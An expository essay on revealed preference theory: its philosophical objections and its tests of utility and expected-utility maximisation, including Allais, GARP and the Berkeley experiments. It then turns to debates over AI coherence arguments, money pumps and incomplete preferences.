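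His argument about welfare is stronger, but it mainly counts against defining welfare by choice. An economist could use other evidence to decide whose welfare matters and still test every model of behaviour against choices alone. On this view, the two drink programs would still have the same preferences, and neither would have any welfare.

### Choices and beliefs

Philosophers have raised a different objection, which Beck calls the argument from belief. We can infer preferences from choices only if we know what the agent believes. Daniel Hausman and others conclude that a preference cannot simply be a pattern in choices, because the same preference can lead to different choices when beliefs differ. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. If Sam had known it was wasabi, the same tastes would probably have led Sam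 to refuse it.

A blog post, *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), gives an example from finance. Stock market returns are slightly predictable over long periods. Some economists attribute this to changes over time in investors' willingness to take risks, and others to investors' irrational expectations. In the standard formula, a price is $p=E[mx]$, where $m$ depends on investors' preferences and $x$ on their expectations. Prices alone cannot show which has changed, but surveys of investors' expectations might.

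Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists need beliefs only to describe the options, a position she calls limited mentalism. According to Beck, her proposal has two conditions. The description of the options must be consistent with what the agent believes about them, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. It must also include any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it was present instead of absent. Sam's option is then "a spoonful of what looks like avocado", and preferences can still be patterns in choices among options described this way.

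If the canteen accidentally swaps the labels on the tea and the coffee, both drink programs will order "tea" and get coffee. An observer who records only what is in the cup will conclude that they prefer coffee, and will mispredict their orders once the canteen corrects the labels. An observer who records the labels instead can fit one ranking to both programs' orders before and after the correction. Hausman's objection and Thoma's reply therefore apply equally to the two programs.

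Beck asks why an observer should include the features that change the agent's choices and leave out the rest. The obvious answer is that the agent cares about those features. In that case, Beck argues, Thoma's method tacitly relies on information about preferences. It would pick out the same features as older proposals that openly rely on what the agent prefers, such as Dreier's rule for deciding when two outcomes are different.

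This rebuttal is not decisive, because an observer can find out that a feature changes someone's choices without knowing why it does. If both methods pick out the same features, Thoma's method misses nothing. But an observer who has to know that Sam mistook wasabi for avocado needs evidence about Sam's beliefs, and choices alone may not provide it. Thoma's reply therefore supports the view that preferences are patterns better than it supports the rule that only choices count as evidence.

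Thoma has also argued that the preferences in economists' models are too detailed to be states of mind. In her example, someone drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices, an economist needs a ranking that includes options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". People rarely think in such terms. On an ordinary day, this person wants coffee without thinking about meetings. Beck replies that a preference could be the whole mechanism that makes her choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, even if she is aware of only part of it.

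### Whether a pattern can explain choices

Economists often explain choices as caused by preferences. But if "she prefers tea" means only that she chooses tea, her preference cannot explain her choice, because an event cannot cause itself.

Dietrich and List conclude that preferences are real mental states, which we infer from behaviour much as physicists infer the existence of electrons. They compare economics with linguistics, where Noam Chomsky argued that we cannot explain how children learn language if we treat them as systems that merely respond to stimuli. Children's grammatical mistakes are not random, and they hardly ever make some possible mistakes, which suggests that they have some inborn capacity for language. But Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't replace preferences with descriptions of brain activity. They argue that a theory can be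 about the mind without being about the brain.

In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) rejects the view of explanation that the objection relies on. On a unificationist account, we explain facts by showing that they fit a pattern that also covers many others. The ranking "tea, coffee, water" accounts for all seven of a drink program's choices, so citing it does more than repeat one of them. Samuelson made a similar point about the firm whose ninety-nine demand functions all follow from a single assumption. The ranking unifies both programs' choices equally well, so on this account it explains both. However, we can't work out from the ranking alone what would happen if we altered one of the programs.

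Beck considers whether preferences could be both patterns in choice and causes of it. Many philosophers hold that one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea, and a coin toss for coffee or nothing over a coin toss for tea or nothing. If a preference is just a choice, then changing the preference for coffee means changing only the first choice, perhaps by guiding the person's hand to the tea. The second choice would stay the same, because whatever led the person to choose coffee would still be there. To change both choices, we would have to change that underlying cause, which Beck thinks is what economists mean by a preference.

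Someone who thinks preferences are patterns in choice could reply that the situation causes the choice. "She prefers tea" would then mean that she chooses tea in certain circumstances, and changing the circumstances would change her choice. Beck answers with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give, and regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would refuse even if everyone else gave. Their choices are the same so far, but if the neighbours start giving, Tony may join them. His regret is evidence of this before any neighbour has given. Beck argues that people who treat preferences as patterns have no simple explanation of why the regret is evidence of what Tony would do.

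The example is a convincing argument for using evidence other than choices, but a weaker one about what preferences are. Tony and Vince would choose differently in some circumstances, so their patterns of choice differ too.

### When the difference matters

The two drink programs are a harder case than Tony and Vince, because they make the same choice from every menu. They differ only in how their choices would change if someone modified them. If a technician raises the calculating program's number for coffee from 2 to 4, it orders coffee instead of tea, both from the menu with just tea and coffee and from the full menu of three drinks. If the technician changes only the lookup program's entry for the tea-and-coffee menu from tea to coffee, it still orders tea from the full menu. Its choices then violate the weak axiom, if we rule out indifference.

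The two programs would also respond differently to a new drink. If the canteen adds juice, eight new menus become possible. Once someone gives the calculating program a number for juice, we can watch it choose tea over juice and juice over coffee, then predict its order from all the other new menus. The lookup program needs a separate entry for each of the eight, so we can't predict the rest with certainty after seeing its orders from two of them.

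Gul and Pesendorfer could correctly reply that all of these differences eventually appear in choices. A few orders after the technician's visit would be enough to tell the programs apart. But predicting the first order after the visit requires knowing how the program works, or how similar programs responded to earlier changes. Schipper quotes the economist Andrew Schotter making the same point about people. We can be confident that a model will keep working when conditions change only if people choose for the reasons the model gives.

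Mentalists can disagree about the two programs. Beck argues that assigning someone a utility function rules out every mechanism that could not have produced their choices. Both programs could have produced the same choices, so a mentalist who requires nothing more could say that the programs have the same preferences. A stricter mentalist might require a single internal state that affects many choices. The calculating program's number for tea is such a state, because it plays a part whenever tea is available, whereas each entry in the lookup program affects the choice from only one menu.

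With more options, choices can rule out a lookup table if we also know roughly how much an agent can store. A hundred drinks make about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible menus, too many for any computer to store. If a program chooses consistently from menus we draw at random, it must be using something more compact than a table. But it may not be calculating utilities, because a list of the hundred drinks in order of preference would be enough.

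## What more is needed to infer expected utility

A program that ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water can choose the best drink on any menu of the three, but the ranking alone doesn't determine whether to take coffee for certain or toss a coin for tea or water. To infer that an agent maximises expected utility, an economist has to observe choices between gambles and apply a stricter test than GARP.

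### The same odds for less money

Economists often study choices between gambles using budgets, as they do for ordinary goods. Suppose a heads ticket costs 2 and a tails ticket costs 1, and each pays 1 if a fair coin lands on its side. An agent spends 10 on four heads tickets and two tails tickets, written (4,2), which gives an equal chance of winning 4 or 2. Buying (2,4) would give the same odds for only 8. For the full 10, the agent could have bought (2.5,5), which pays more than (2,4) whichever way the coin lands. So no expected utility maximiser who wants more money and believes the coin is fair would buy (4,2).

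Yet this purchase cannot violate GARP, because a cycle needs at least two different purchases. The test treats heads tickets and tails tickets as different goods, so it allows a preference for heads tickets just as it allows a preference for bread. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) uses a purchase of this kind to show that a single choice can refute expected utility.

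The purchase makes sense if the agent thinks heads is more likely. An agent whose utility from winning $x$ is $\ln x$ divides its money in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. If it thinks heads has an 80% chance, it spends 8 on heads tickets and 2 on tails tickets, which buys exactly (4,2). The choice is evidence against expected utility only if the economist knows what probabilities the agent assigns.

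### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning lists of prizes with their probabilities. Under a fair coin, (4,2) and (2,4) are the same lottery. An agent's preferences over lotteries have an expected utility representation exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. The other two are:

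- Continuity: if A is strictly better than B, and B strictly better than C, then B is worse than some gamble between A and C and better than another.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change their ranking. For every lottery $C$ and every probability $p$ above zero,

$$A\succeq B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad pA+(1-p)C\ \succeq\ pB+(1-p)C.$$

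GARP tests transitivity, together with the assumption that more is better. It gives little evidence of completeness, since an agent that has to buy something will choose even between options it cannot rank. *Revealed Rationality* points out that continuity places no restriction on preferences over a finite set of options. GARP also does not test independence, because it compares whole bundles and does not use the odds.

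A well-known pattern of choices, the Allais paradox, violates independence without forming a cycle. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) gives these figures:

| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Gamble 1 pays $1 million for certain. Gamble 2 has a 10% chance of paying $5 million, an 89% chance of paying $1 million, and a 1% chance of paying nothing. Gamble 3 has an 11% chance of paying $1 million, and gamble 4 has a 10% chance of paying $5 million; otherwise they pay nothing. Many people choose gamble 1 over gamble 2, and gamble 4 over gamble 3. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice maximises expected utility only if 11% of the utility of $1 million exceeds 10% of the utility of $5 million. The second choice requires the reverse, so no utility function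 over money can satisfy both. But a test for cycles would not detect this conflict, because the two menus have no gamble in common.

The contradiction appears once we assume independence. Gambles 1 and 2 both include an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing turns gamble 1 into gamble 3 and gamble 2 into gamble 4, so anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 must also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. Caradonna and Chambers (2025), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, call such contradictions hidden cycles. They give a general test that covers independence and many other axioms on any kind of menu, but warn that it may be hard to apply in practice.

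### Tests when the odds are known

For purchases like the heads and tails tickets, economists have more practical tests. The earliest ones assume that the agent is risk-averse, so that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. As with bread and wine, the last penny spent on each kind of ticket must add the same expected utility. If $u'(x)$ is the utility of one more unit of money for someone who already has $x$, this means that

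$$\frac{u'(x_1)}{u'(x_2)}=\frac{p_1/\pi_1}{p_2/\pi_2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the ticket prices and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of heads and tails.

Dziewulski and colleagues credit Green and Srivastava (1986) and Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014) with building on Varian's work. Green and Srivastava's approach resembles the Afriat inequalities, but it uses a utility number for each payment in the record instead of each bundle, and it divides prices by probabilities. Kubler, Selden and Wei's axiom, as Echenique presents it, can be checked without finding any unknown numbers. The economist lists pairs of payments, with the larger payment first in each pair. Each purchase must supply as many first payments as second payments. For each pair, the economist divides the probability-adjusted price of the first payment by that of the second. The record passes if the product of these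 ratios is at most 1 for every such list.

The two payments in (4,2) form a pair by themselves. With a fair coin, the adjusted prices are 4 and 2, and their ratio is 2, so the purchase fails the test. If the probability of heads were two thirds, both adjusted prices would be 3 and the purchase would just pass. A risk-averse agent who buys (4,2) must therefore think heads at least twice as likely as tails.

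Other violations appear only when we combine purchases. Suppose the coin is fair and an agent buys (8,1) at prices (1,2) and (6,3) at prices (1,4). Each time it buys more of the cheaper ticket. The purchases satisfy GARP, since (6,3) would have cost 12 when the agent spent only 10 on (8,1). But buying (6,3) requires an extra unit of money to be worth four times as much to someone with 3 as to someone with 6. If the agent is risk-averse, the extra unit must then be worth at least four times as much to someone with 1 as to someone with 8, but buying (8,1) requires it to be worth exactly twice as much. The purchases therefore violate Kubler, Selden and Wei's axiom, since pairing 8 with 6 and 3 with 1 gives a product of $\tfrac11\times\tfrac42=2$.

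These two purchases rule out risk aversion but not expected utility. Polisson and colleagues developed a test that doesn't assume risk aversion, and proved that the economist needs to consider only the payments in the record, plus zero. Here these are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 8, and we can give them utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 10. Because the coin is fair, we can rank bundles by adding their two utilities. The bundle (8,1) scores 11, more than any other combination of these payments that the agent could afford that day. The bundle (6,3) scores 12, again the highest available. The purchases therefore fit an agent who maximises expected utility. This agent likes some risks, because each extra unit of money adds more utility between 3 and 6 than between 1 and 3.

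This short list of payments is enough because we can assume at first that utility is constant between them. Rounding every payment in a bundle down to the nearest one on the list then leaves the bundle's utility unchanged, and the rounded bundle is still affordable. Polisson and colleagues show that this step function can always be replaced by a continuous, strictly increasing one. In Afriat's theorem, requiring concavity never changes whether the data pass, but here it can turn a pass into a failure. For the single purchase of (4,2), the test without risk aversion requires only that the agent think heads more likely than tails.

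Some records fail even this more lenient test without any purchase as obviously bad as (4,2). The following case, with a fair coin, applies a general example from Polisson and colleagues:

| Prices | Bought | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (4,4) for 12 | (6,3) for 12 |
| (2,1) | (6,6) for 18 | (4,10) for 18 |
| (3,1) | (3,10) for 19 | (4,6) for 18 |

Suppose we pick one of the three bought bundles at random and then toss the coin. The possible payments are 3, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 10, all equally likely. Picking one of the rejected bundles at random gives the same six payments, so the two mixtures are the same lottery and neither can be better. Yet independence requires the first to be strictly better, because each bought bundle is at least as good as the one rejected for it and (3,10) is strictly better than the cheaper (4,6). Polisson and colleagues use a 1975 result by Peter Fishburn to show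 that a record fails their test exactly when it contains a contradiction of this form.

These purchases satisfy GARP and fit an agent who gives the worse outcome a weight of two thirds, whichever side of the coin produces it. This is an example of rank-dependent utility, which drops independence but still implies that agents prefer better odds.

### Tests when the odds are unknown

Outside the laboratory, economists rarely know what probabilities an agent assigns to outcomes. In 2015, Echenique and Kota Saito gave a test for whether some belief and some risk-averse utility function explain a record of choices. As *Revealed Rationality* describes it, the economist again pairs larger payments with smaller ones, but each outcome of the coin must now also appear as often among the larger payments as among the smaller ones. The unknown probabilities then cancel when the economist multiplies the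 ratios, so the economist can use the prices alone.

The purchase of (4,2) at prices (2,1) passes this test, because its only pair has heads first and tails second, and no other pair balances it. Suppose the agent also buys (1,2) at prices (1,2). This adds a pair with tails first and heads second, so the list of two pairs is balanced. The price ratios are 2 and 2, and their product of 4 violates the axiom. The first purchase requires the agent to think heads more likely than tails, because it bought more heads tickets when they were more expensive than tails tickets. The second requires the opposite belief for the same reason. The two purchases still satisfy GARP, because the agent spent only 5 on (1,2), when (4,2) would have cost 8.

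Economists can drop the assumption of risk aversion by testing one possible belief at a time. Polisson and colleagues note that with two outcomes, checking every probability to two decimal places takes at most 99 tests, each easy for a computer.

### When money is worth more in one outcome

All these tests assume that a given sum of money has the same utility however the coin lands. Suppose instead that if the coin lands heads, the agent falls ill and has to spend 3 on medicine. The agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely, and its utility is the logarithm of the money it has left. With 10 to spend at prices (2,1), it first buys three heads tickets for 6 to cover the medicine. It then divides the remaining 4 equally, buying one more heads ticket and two tails tickets. This agent also ends up with (4,2), without thinking heads more likely than tails.

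More purchases could distinguish this agent from the one who gives heads an 80% chance, because the cost of the medicine stays at 3 however much the agent spends. In other cases no purchase could help. Expected utility depends on each probability only through its product with the utility in that outcome, so we can double one and halve the other without changing anything. For example,

$$0.8\ln x_1+0.2\ln x_2 \;=\; 0.5\,(1.6\ln x_1)+0.5\,(0.4\ln x_2).$$

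The left side describes an agent who thinks heads has an 80% chance and values money equally in both outcomes. The right side describes one who thinks the odds are equal but for whom money matters four times as much after heads. They make the same choice from every possible budget. An economist who applies Echenique and Saito's test to the second agent's purchases will find that they pass, and will wrongly infer that the agent thinks heads has an 80% chance.

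If the two agents learned that the coin was fair, the first would switch from (4,2) to (2.5,5), while the second would keep buying (4,2). But to use this evidence, the economist has to know that the information changed only the agent's beliefs. Alternatively, the economist can assume that money is worth the same to the agent in every outcome, which is reasonable for small prizes in a laboratory but much less so for health insurance.

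### How people do on the stricter tests

Hardly anyone satisfies expected utility exactly over many choices. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) reports that only five of more than 3,000 participants in three online surveys did so when they knew the odds. One of these surveys was the Dutch experiment, in which 22.8% of subjects never violated GARP. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), Echenique, Imai and Saito also found that many subjects in these surveys made choices consistent with utility maximisation but not with expected utility.

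Most researchers therefore calculate an efficiency index for each theory instead of requiring an exact fit. Polisson and colleagues did this for the 93 subjects of the earlier Berkeley experiment, who divided money between two accounts with known odds. The table shows how many met each standard. The middle row requires GARP and also that the utility function rank better odds higher. The purchase of (4,2) violated the second requirement.

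| Requirement | Exactly | Index of 0.95 | Index of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 16 | 61 | 75 |
| GARP and better odds | 4 | 49 | 63 |
| Expected utility | 2 | 30 | 48 |

Of the 61 subjects who came within 5% of maximising some utility function, 31 did not come within 5% of maximising expected utility. The odds made a large difference. When the accounts were equally likely to pay, all 30 subjects who met the "better odds" standard at 0.9 also met the standard for expected utility. When one account was twice as likely to pay as the other, only 18 of 33 did, although rank-dependent utility fitted all 33.

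The first of these results is weaker support for expected utility than it looks. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) simulated subjects who chose at random except that they always respected better odds. More than 80% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two equally likely accounts, compared with only a little over 20% with three accounts.

Dembo and colleagues therefore gave 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA 50 budgets each to divide among three accounts that were equally likely to pay out. On this harder test, 63.1% of the students scored above 0.95 for GARP, which checks whether choices fit some utility function. The share fell to 28.0% when the utility function also had to rank better odds higher, and to 16.1% when the choices had to fit expected utility. So about three quarters of the students who nearly maximised some utility function were not close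 to maximising expected utility.

Most of them already failed at the "better odds" stage, before the test included independence. For 143 of the 168 subjects, the shortfall up to that stage was larger than the further drop to expected utility. Dembo and colleagues conclude that theories which relax only independence, such as rank-dependent utility, can explain little more of most people's choices than expected utility does. Their simulations support this, since random choosers with similar "better odds" scores fell further short of expected utility than real subjects did. However, each score reflects a subject's worst violation, so one careless purchase like (4,2) can hide a milder breach of independence. The researchers got nearly the same result when they repeated the comparison on random halves of each subject's choices, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

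The subjects in that experiment knew the odds. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed a matching experiment in which 154 subjects knew only that the second account had a one-third chance of paying. The other two accounts shared the remaining two-thirds chance in unknown proportions. Expected utility fit the choices about as well as it had with known odds. Allowing for unequal beliefs about the two uncertain accounts barely improved the fit, and equal odds were close to the best single belief.

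Some choices in such an experiment fit no single belief. Suppose someone buys (2,3,1) at prices (1,2,3) and (1,3,2) at prices (3,2,1). Each time they put more into the second account than into the cheapest one. To justify the first purchase, they must think the first account has less than a one-third chance, and to justify the second purchase, they must think the same of the third account. But the second account's chance is one third, so the other two chances must add up to two thirds and cannot both be below one third. The purchases still satisfy GARP, and they are natural for someone with ambiguity aversion, who pays extra to avoid unknown odds.

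With equal odds for all three accounts, 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility. The share rose to 68.2% under a much looser standard, which requires only that the utility function treat the two uncertain accounts alike and be consistent with the odds the subjects knew. This share is an upper limit for a family of theories that includes those designed for ambiguity aversion.

Beliefs and attitudes are hard to separate in these theories too. Suppose an agent gives a weight of one half to the worse of the two uncertain payments and one sixth to the better. It may consider every split of the odds and give the worst split more weight than the best. Or it may consider only splits that give each uncertain account at least a one-sixth chance, and judge each option by the worst of them. The agent would make the same choices from every budget either way.

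## What revealed preference implies for coherence arguments

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that self-improving AI systems would come to maximise expected utility, because any other way of choosing would expose them to losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, developed this coherence argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It runs as follows:

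1. If no expected utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.
3. So some expected utility function fits the choices of any sufficiently capable agent.

No record of choices could establish the first premise, because it covers every possible agent. But a single agent that fits no expected utility function and never follows a dominated strategy would refute it. The second premise is about how capable agents behave, so tests on them can support it or count against it. The conclusion is a claim about dispositions, since it covers choices from menus the agent will never face.

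The conclusion of a coherence argument describes an agent's choices, not the mechanism that produces them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1,000,000 to save one life and refuses to pay $100,000 to save three, moving the money would save more lives. If no such change would help, we can find a price per life that separates what the administrator bought from what they refused, leaving aside options too large for the budget. But the administrator may never have thought of a price. If they accept everything below $500,000 a life and refuse everything above $600,000, any price in between fits their choices equally well.

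### What the theorems assume

Yudkowsky describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that support the first premise. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for this premise and argued that none of them states it.

Some theorems cited in coherence arguments have nothing to do with losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not describe what happens to an agent that violates its axioms, and neither does a similar theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book theorems do concern losses: an agent will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss exactly when its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability (or, in another version, when it updates them in the wrong way). But these theorems restrict only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

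The complete class theorem comes closest. It covers agents that choose in advance a plan for responding to each observation, and it shows that such a plan is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible state a probability above zero. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Recent work still uses the term "coherence theorem" loosely. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) counts results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's as coherence theorems only if the term covers almost anything that connects axioms of rationality with expected utility. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classical coherence theorem, then gives a separate reason to expect agents to satisfy its axioms: cyclic trades cost an agent money, so competition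 may favour agents that maximise something. This argument about selection is reasonable, but it supports only one of the four axioms.

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. An agent that always chooses something may still have gaps in its preferences. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle the choice, the person has a gap and is not indifferent. The office worker who cared about both light and quiet had such a gap.

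### Avoiding losses without complete preferences

Suppose this worker has desk A with a bonus of 1. They can swap both for desk B, then swap B for desk A without the bonus. As before, desk A scores 10 for light and 7 for quiet, desk B scores the reverse, and each unit of money adds 1 to both scores. Neither swap goes against the worker's preferences, but a worker who makes both loses the bonus and gains nothing.

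But the worker doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley proposes never choosing an option that you consider worse than one you have already turned down. A worker who follows this rule and has swapped A plus 1 for B will refuse plain A. They don't prefer A to B, so refusing doesn't go against their preferences.

An agent can always follow the rule without acting against its preferences if it knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent gives up an option X only if it can later reach some option Y that is no worse than X. When it gets there, it can choose Y, or something better than Y if that is available. By transitivity, the better option is also no worse than X.

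An observer might still conclude that this worker is inconsistent. Suppose desks A and B are both free one week, and the worker takes A. The next week the choice is between A plus 1 and B, and the worker takes B. For anyone who likes money, these choices form a cycle:

$$A \succeq B \succeq A{+}1 \succ A.$$

No utility function that rises with money fits these choices. But if only the worker's final desk matters, the worker has lost nothing, because no other plan would have led to a desk better than B on both scores. This is a counterexample to the first premise.

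The verdict changes if the benefits of each week at a desk add up. The worker's total is then 17 for light and 17 for quiet, whereas taking B first and then A plus 1 would have given 18 for each. A worker who knew both menus in advance could have seen this by comparing whole plans, but one who didn't know a bonus was coming could not. A list of menus and choices doesn't show what the worker expected or whether the weeks add up, so a violation in choice data does not establish that the agent followed a dominated strategy.

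### Gustafsson's money pumps

The tea, coffee and water trades are a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The pump fails if the agent knows that all three trades are coming and looks ahead. It will then buy the coffee and stop, because accepting the tea would lead it to pay for water again.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, designs pumps that work even on agents with cyclic preferences who foresee their own later choices. Suppose such an agent has tea and receives up to three offers, each made only if it refuses the one before. The first is to pay a penny to keep the tea and end the offers, the second is to swap the tea for coffee, and the third is to swap the tea for water. The agent prefers water to tea, so it would accept the third offer. It prefers coffee to water, so it would accept the second offer rather than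 end up with water. It prefers tea minus a penny to coffee, so it accepts the first offer, although it could have kept the tea for free by refusing all three.

This argument against cycles does not assume that preferences are complete, so the case for acyclic preferences is stronger than the case for expected utility. But an agent with acyclic preferences may still fail a test like GARP. The office worker's strict preferences contain no cycle, yet their choices formed one.

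Gustafsson's money pump for completeness uses four offers. The table applies it to the worker, who starts at desk A without a bonus. Accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Light | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, less 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Second | A, less 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Third | B | 7 | 10 |
| Fourth | B, less 1 | 6 | 9 |
| (refuse all four) | A | 10 | 7 |

Gustafsson argues that a rational agent with gaps takes precautions: it does not pass up an option for something that might turn out worse and cannot turn out better. We can reason backwards from the fourth offer, which the worker might accept or refuse because neither result is better on both scores. Refusing the third offer therefore risks B less 1 and cannot lead to anything better than B, so the worker would accept B. At the second offer, the worker is in effect choosing between A less 2 and B, and might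 take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks A less 2 and cannot lead to anything better than A less 1, so a cautious worker accepts it and pays 1 to stay at a desk that was free.

The argument depends on an assumption Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. Thornley's rule violates this assumption. A worker who has turned down B will not accept B less 1, so they can safely refuse every offer and keep desk A. Gustafsson replies that a rejected option is a sunk cost and should no longer matter, and he rejects the general strategy of avoiding money pumps by sticking to a plan.

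Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but the coherence argument is a prediction, and it works only if gaps in preferences harm the agents that have them. An agent that remembers what it turned down, and so never pays without gaining anything, is under no pressure from money pumps to change, even if its reasons are bad. Gustafsson says that his argument against cycles does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful.

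Sticking to a plan also helps against his money pump for independence. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a second round, where they would get an even chance of $3 million. They know that if they reach that round, they will be offered $1 million in exchange for the even chance, and that they would accept. Keeping the ticket therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, so they would rather pay a small sum now to swap it for a one-in-three chance of $3 million with no later offer. Someone who resolves to refuse the later offer, and does so, gets the same chance for free by keeping the ticket.

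Gaps in preferences raise a further doubt about independence. In the usual theory of choice with gaps, an agent prefers one gamble to another if its average is higher on every score, a rule that satisfies independence. Suppose desk C scores 8 for both light and quiet. The worker prefers neither A nor B to C, yet a coin toss between A and B averages 8.5 on both scores, so the theory ranks the toss above C. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) argues that we should give up independence rather than accept this ranking. Under its axiom of Negative Dominance, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other.

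### Whether agents gain by closing the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps would do better to fill them in, even by its own standards. They compare such an agent to two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping:

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

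John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

Suppose John and David start with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. They then receive one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. If they use their vetoes, they keep what they have. If they agree in advance to give them up, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. Anchovy is as likely as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so John's average rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5. If they started with anchovy two thirds of the time, David could again keep the chance of anchovy unchanged by giving up his veto only half the time.

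Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another and cannot rank some third option against either. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent has a reason to commit itself to more complete ones. If there is no such third option, a utility function already fits the agent's preferences, with options it cannot rank counted as ties.

In comments on the post, Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto, not the gaps. An agent can instead compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence if another is at least as good on every score and better on one. Such an agent accepts the anchovy when it knows that it can then swap it for pepperoni, so it gets the benefit of the agreement without having to make one.

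Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley then extended the rule to uncertain offers. Suppose that half the time, accepting the anchovy is followed by an offer of pepperoni, which the agent would take with probability $p$. Accepting the anchovy then gives pepperoni with probability $p/2$ and anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare this gamble with keeping the mushroom, and it follows a dominated strategy only if it picks the one it likes less. If it doesn't know that the pepperoni offer is possible, it may miss out, but it has no reason to change its preferences because of a loss it hasn't noticed.

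This answers the claim that the agent itself would see a need to change, but it doesn't cover a designer or training process that shapes an agent unable to plan ahead. Thornley accepts that a designer could sometimes improve results by filling in the gaps in such an agent's preferences. Whether this helps depends on which offers are common. Suppose the agent cannot rank A and B. Half the time, choosing A means missing an improved version of A, and the other half, choosing B means missing an improved version of B. If the designer makes the agent always choose A, or always choose B, it will still miss an improvement half the time.

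Wentworth also noticed that the agents in Thornley's examples have no reason to keep the gaps in their preferences, and Thornley agreed that he had not solved this problem. Another commenter pointed out that Thornley's rule tends to fill in these gaps, because each rejected option limits what the agent can choose later. Thornley agreed, but said that this might take a very long time. An agent that avoids losses can therefore keep its gaps, but these arguments don't rule out a training process that happens to remove them.

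Observers could easily miss gaps in an agent's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the data used to align AI systems with human values generally come from people who had to pick one of two options and could not call them incomparable. Adding a small bonus to each option in turn can still reveal a gap, but the effort of moving or a status quo bias can produce the same pattern, as the desk example showed.

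### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales raises different objections. He first points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. In Gustafsson's example, a person violates continuity by wanting a second candy bar but refusing to accept any risk of sudden death to get it, however small. Such a person might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of death, and just as much to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or less. That may be a poor bargain, but they get something for the penny each time, so they don't suffer a guaranteed loss. Bales suggests that we could drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption, and still have a useful model.

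His objection to the second premise is that immunity to money pumps may not be worth the effort. Immunity helps only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the right offers. Even then, the exploiter could often use better information, lies or threats instead, and these work on expected utility maximisers too. Exact expected utility calculations quickly become too large for any computer when the agent distinguishes many possible situations. The effort might be better spent on, for example, learning about financial markets. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they survive fierce competition.

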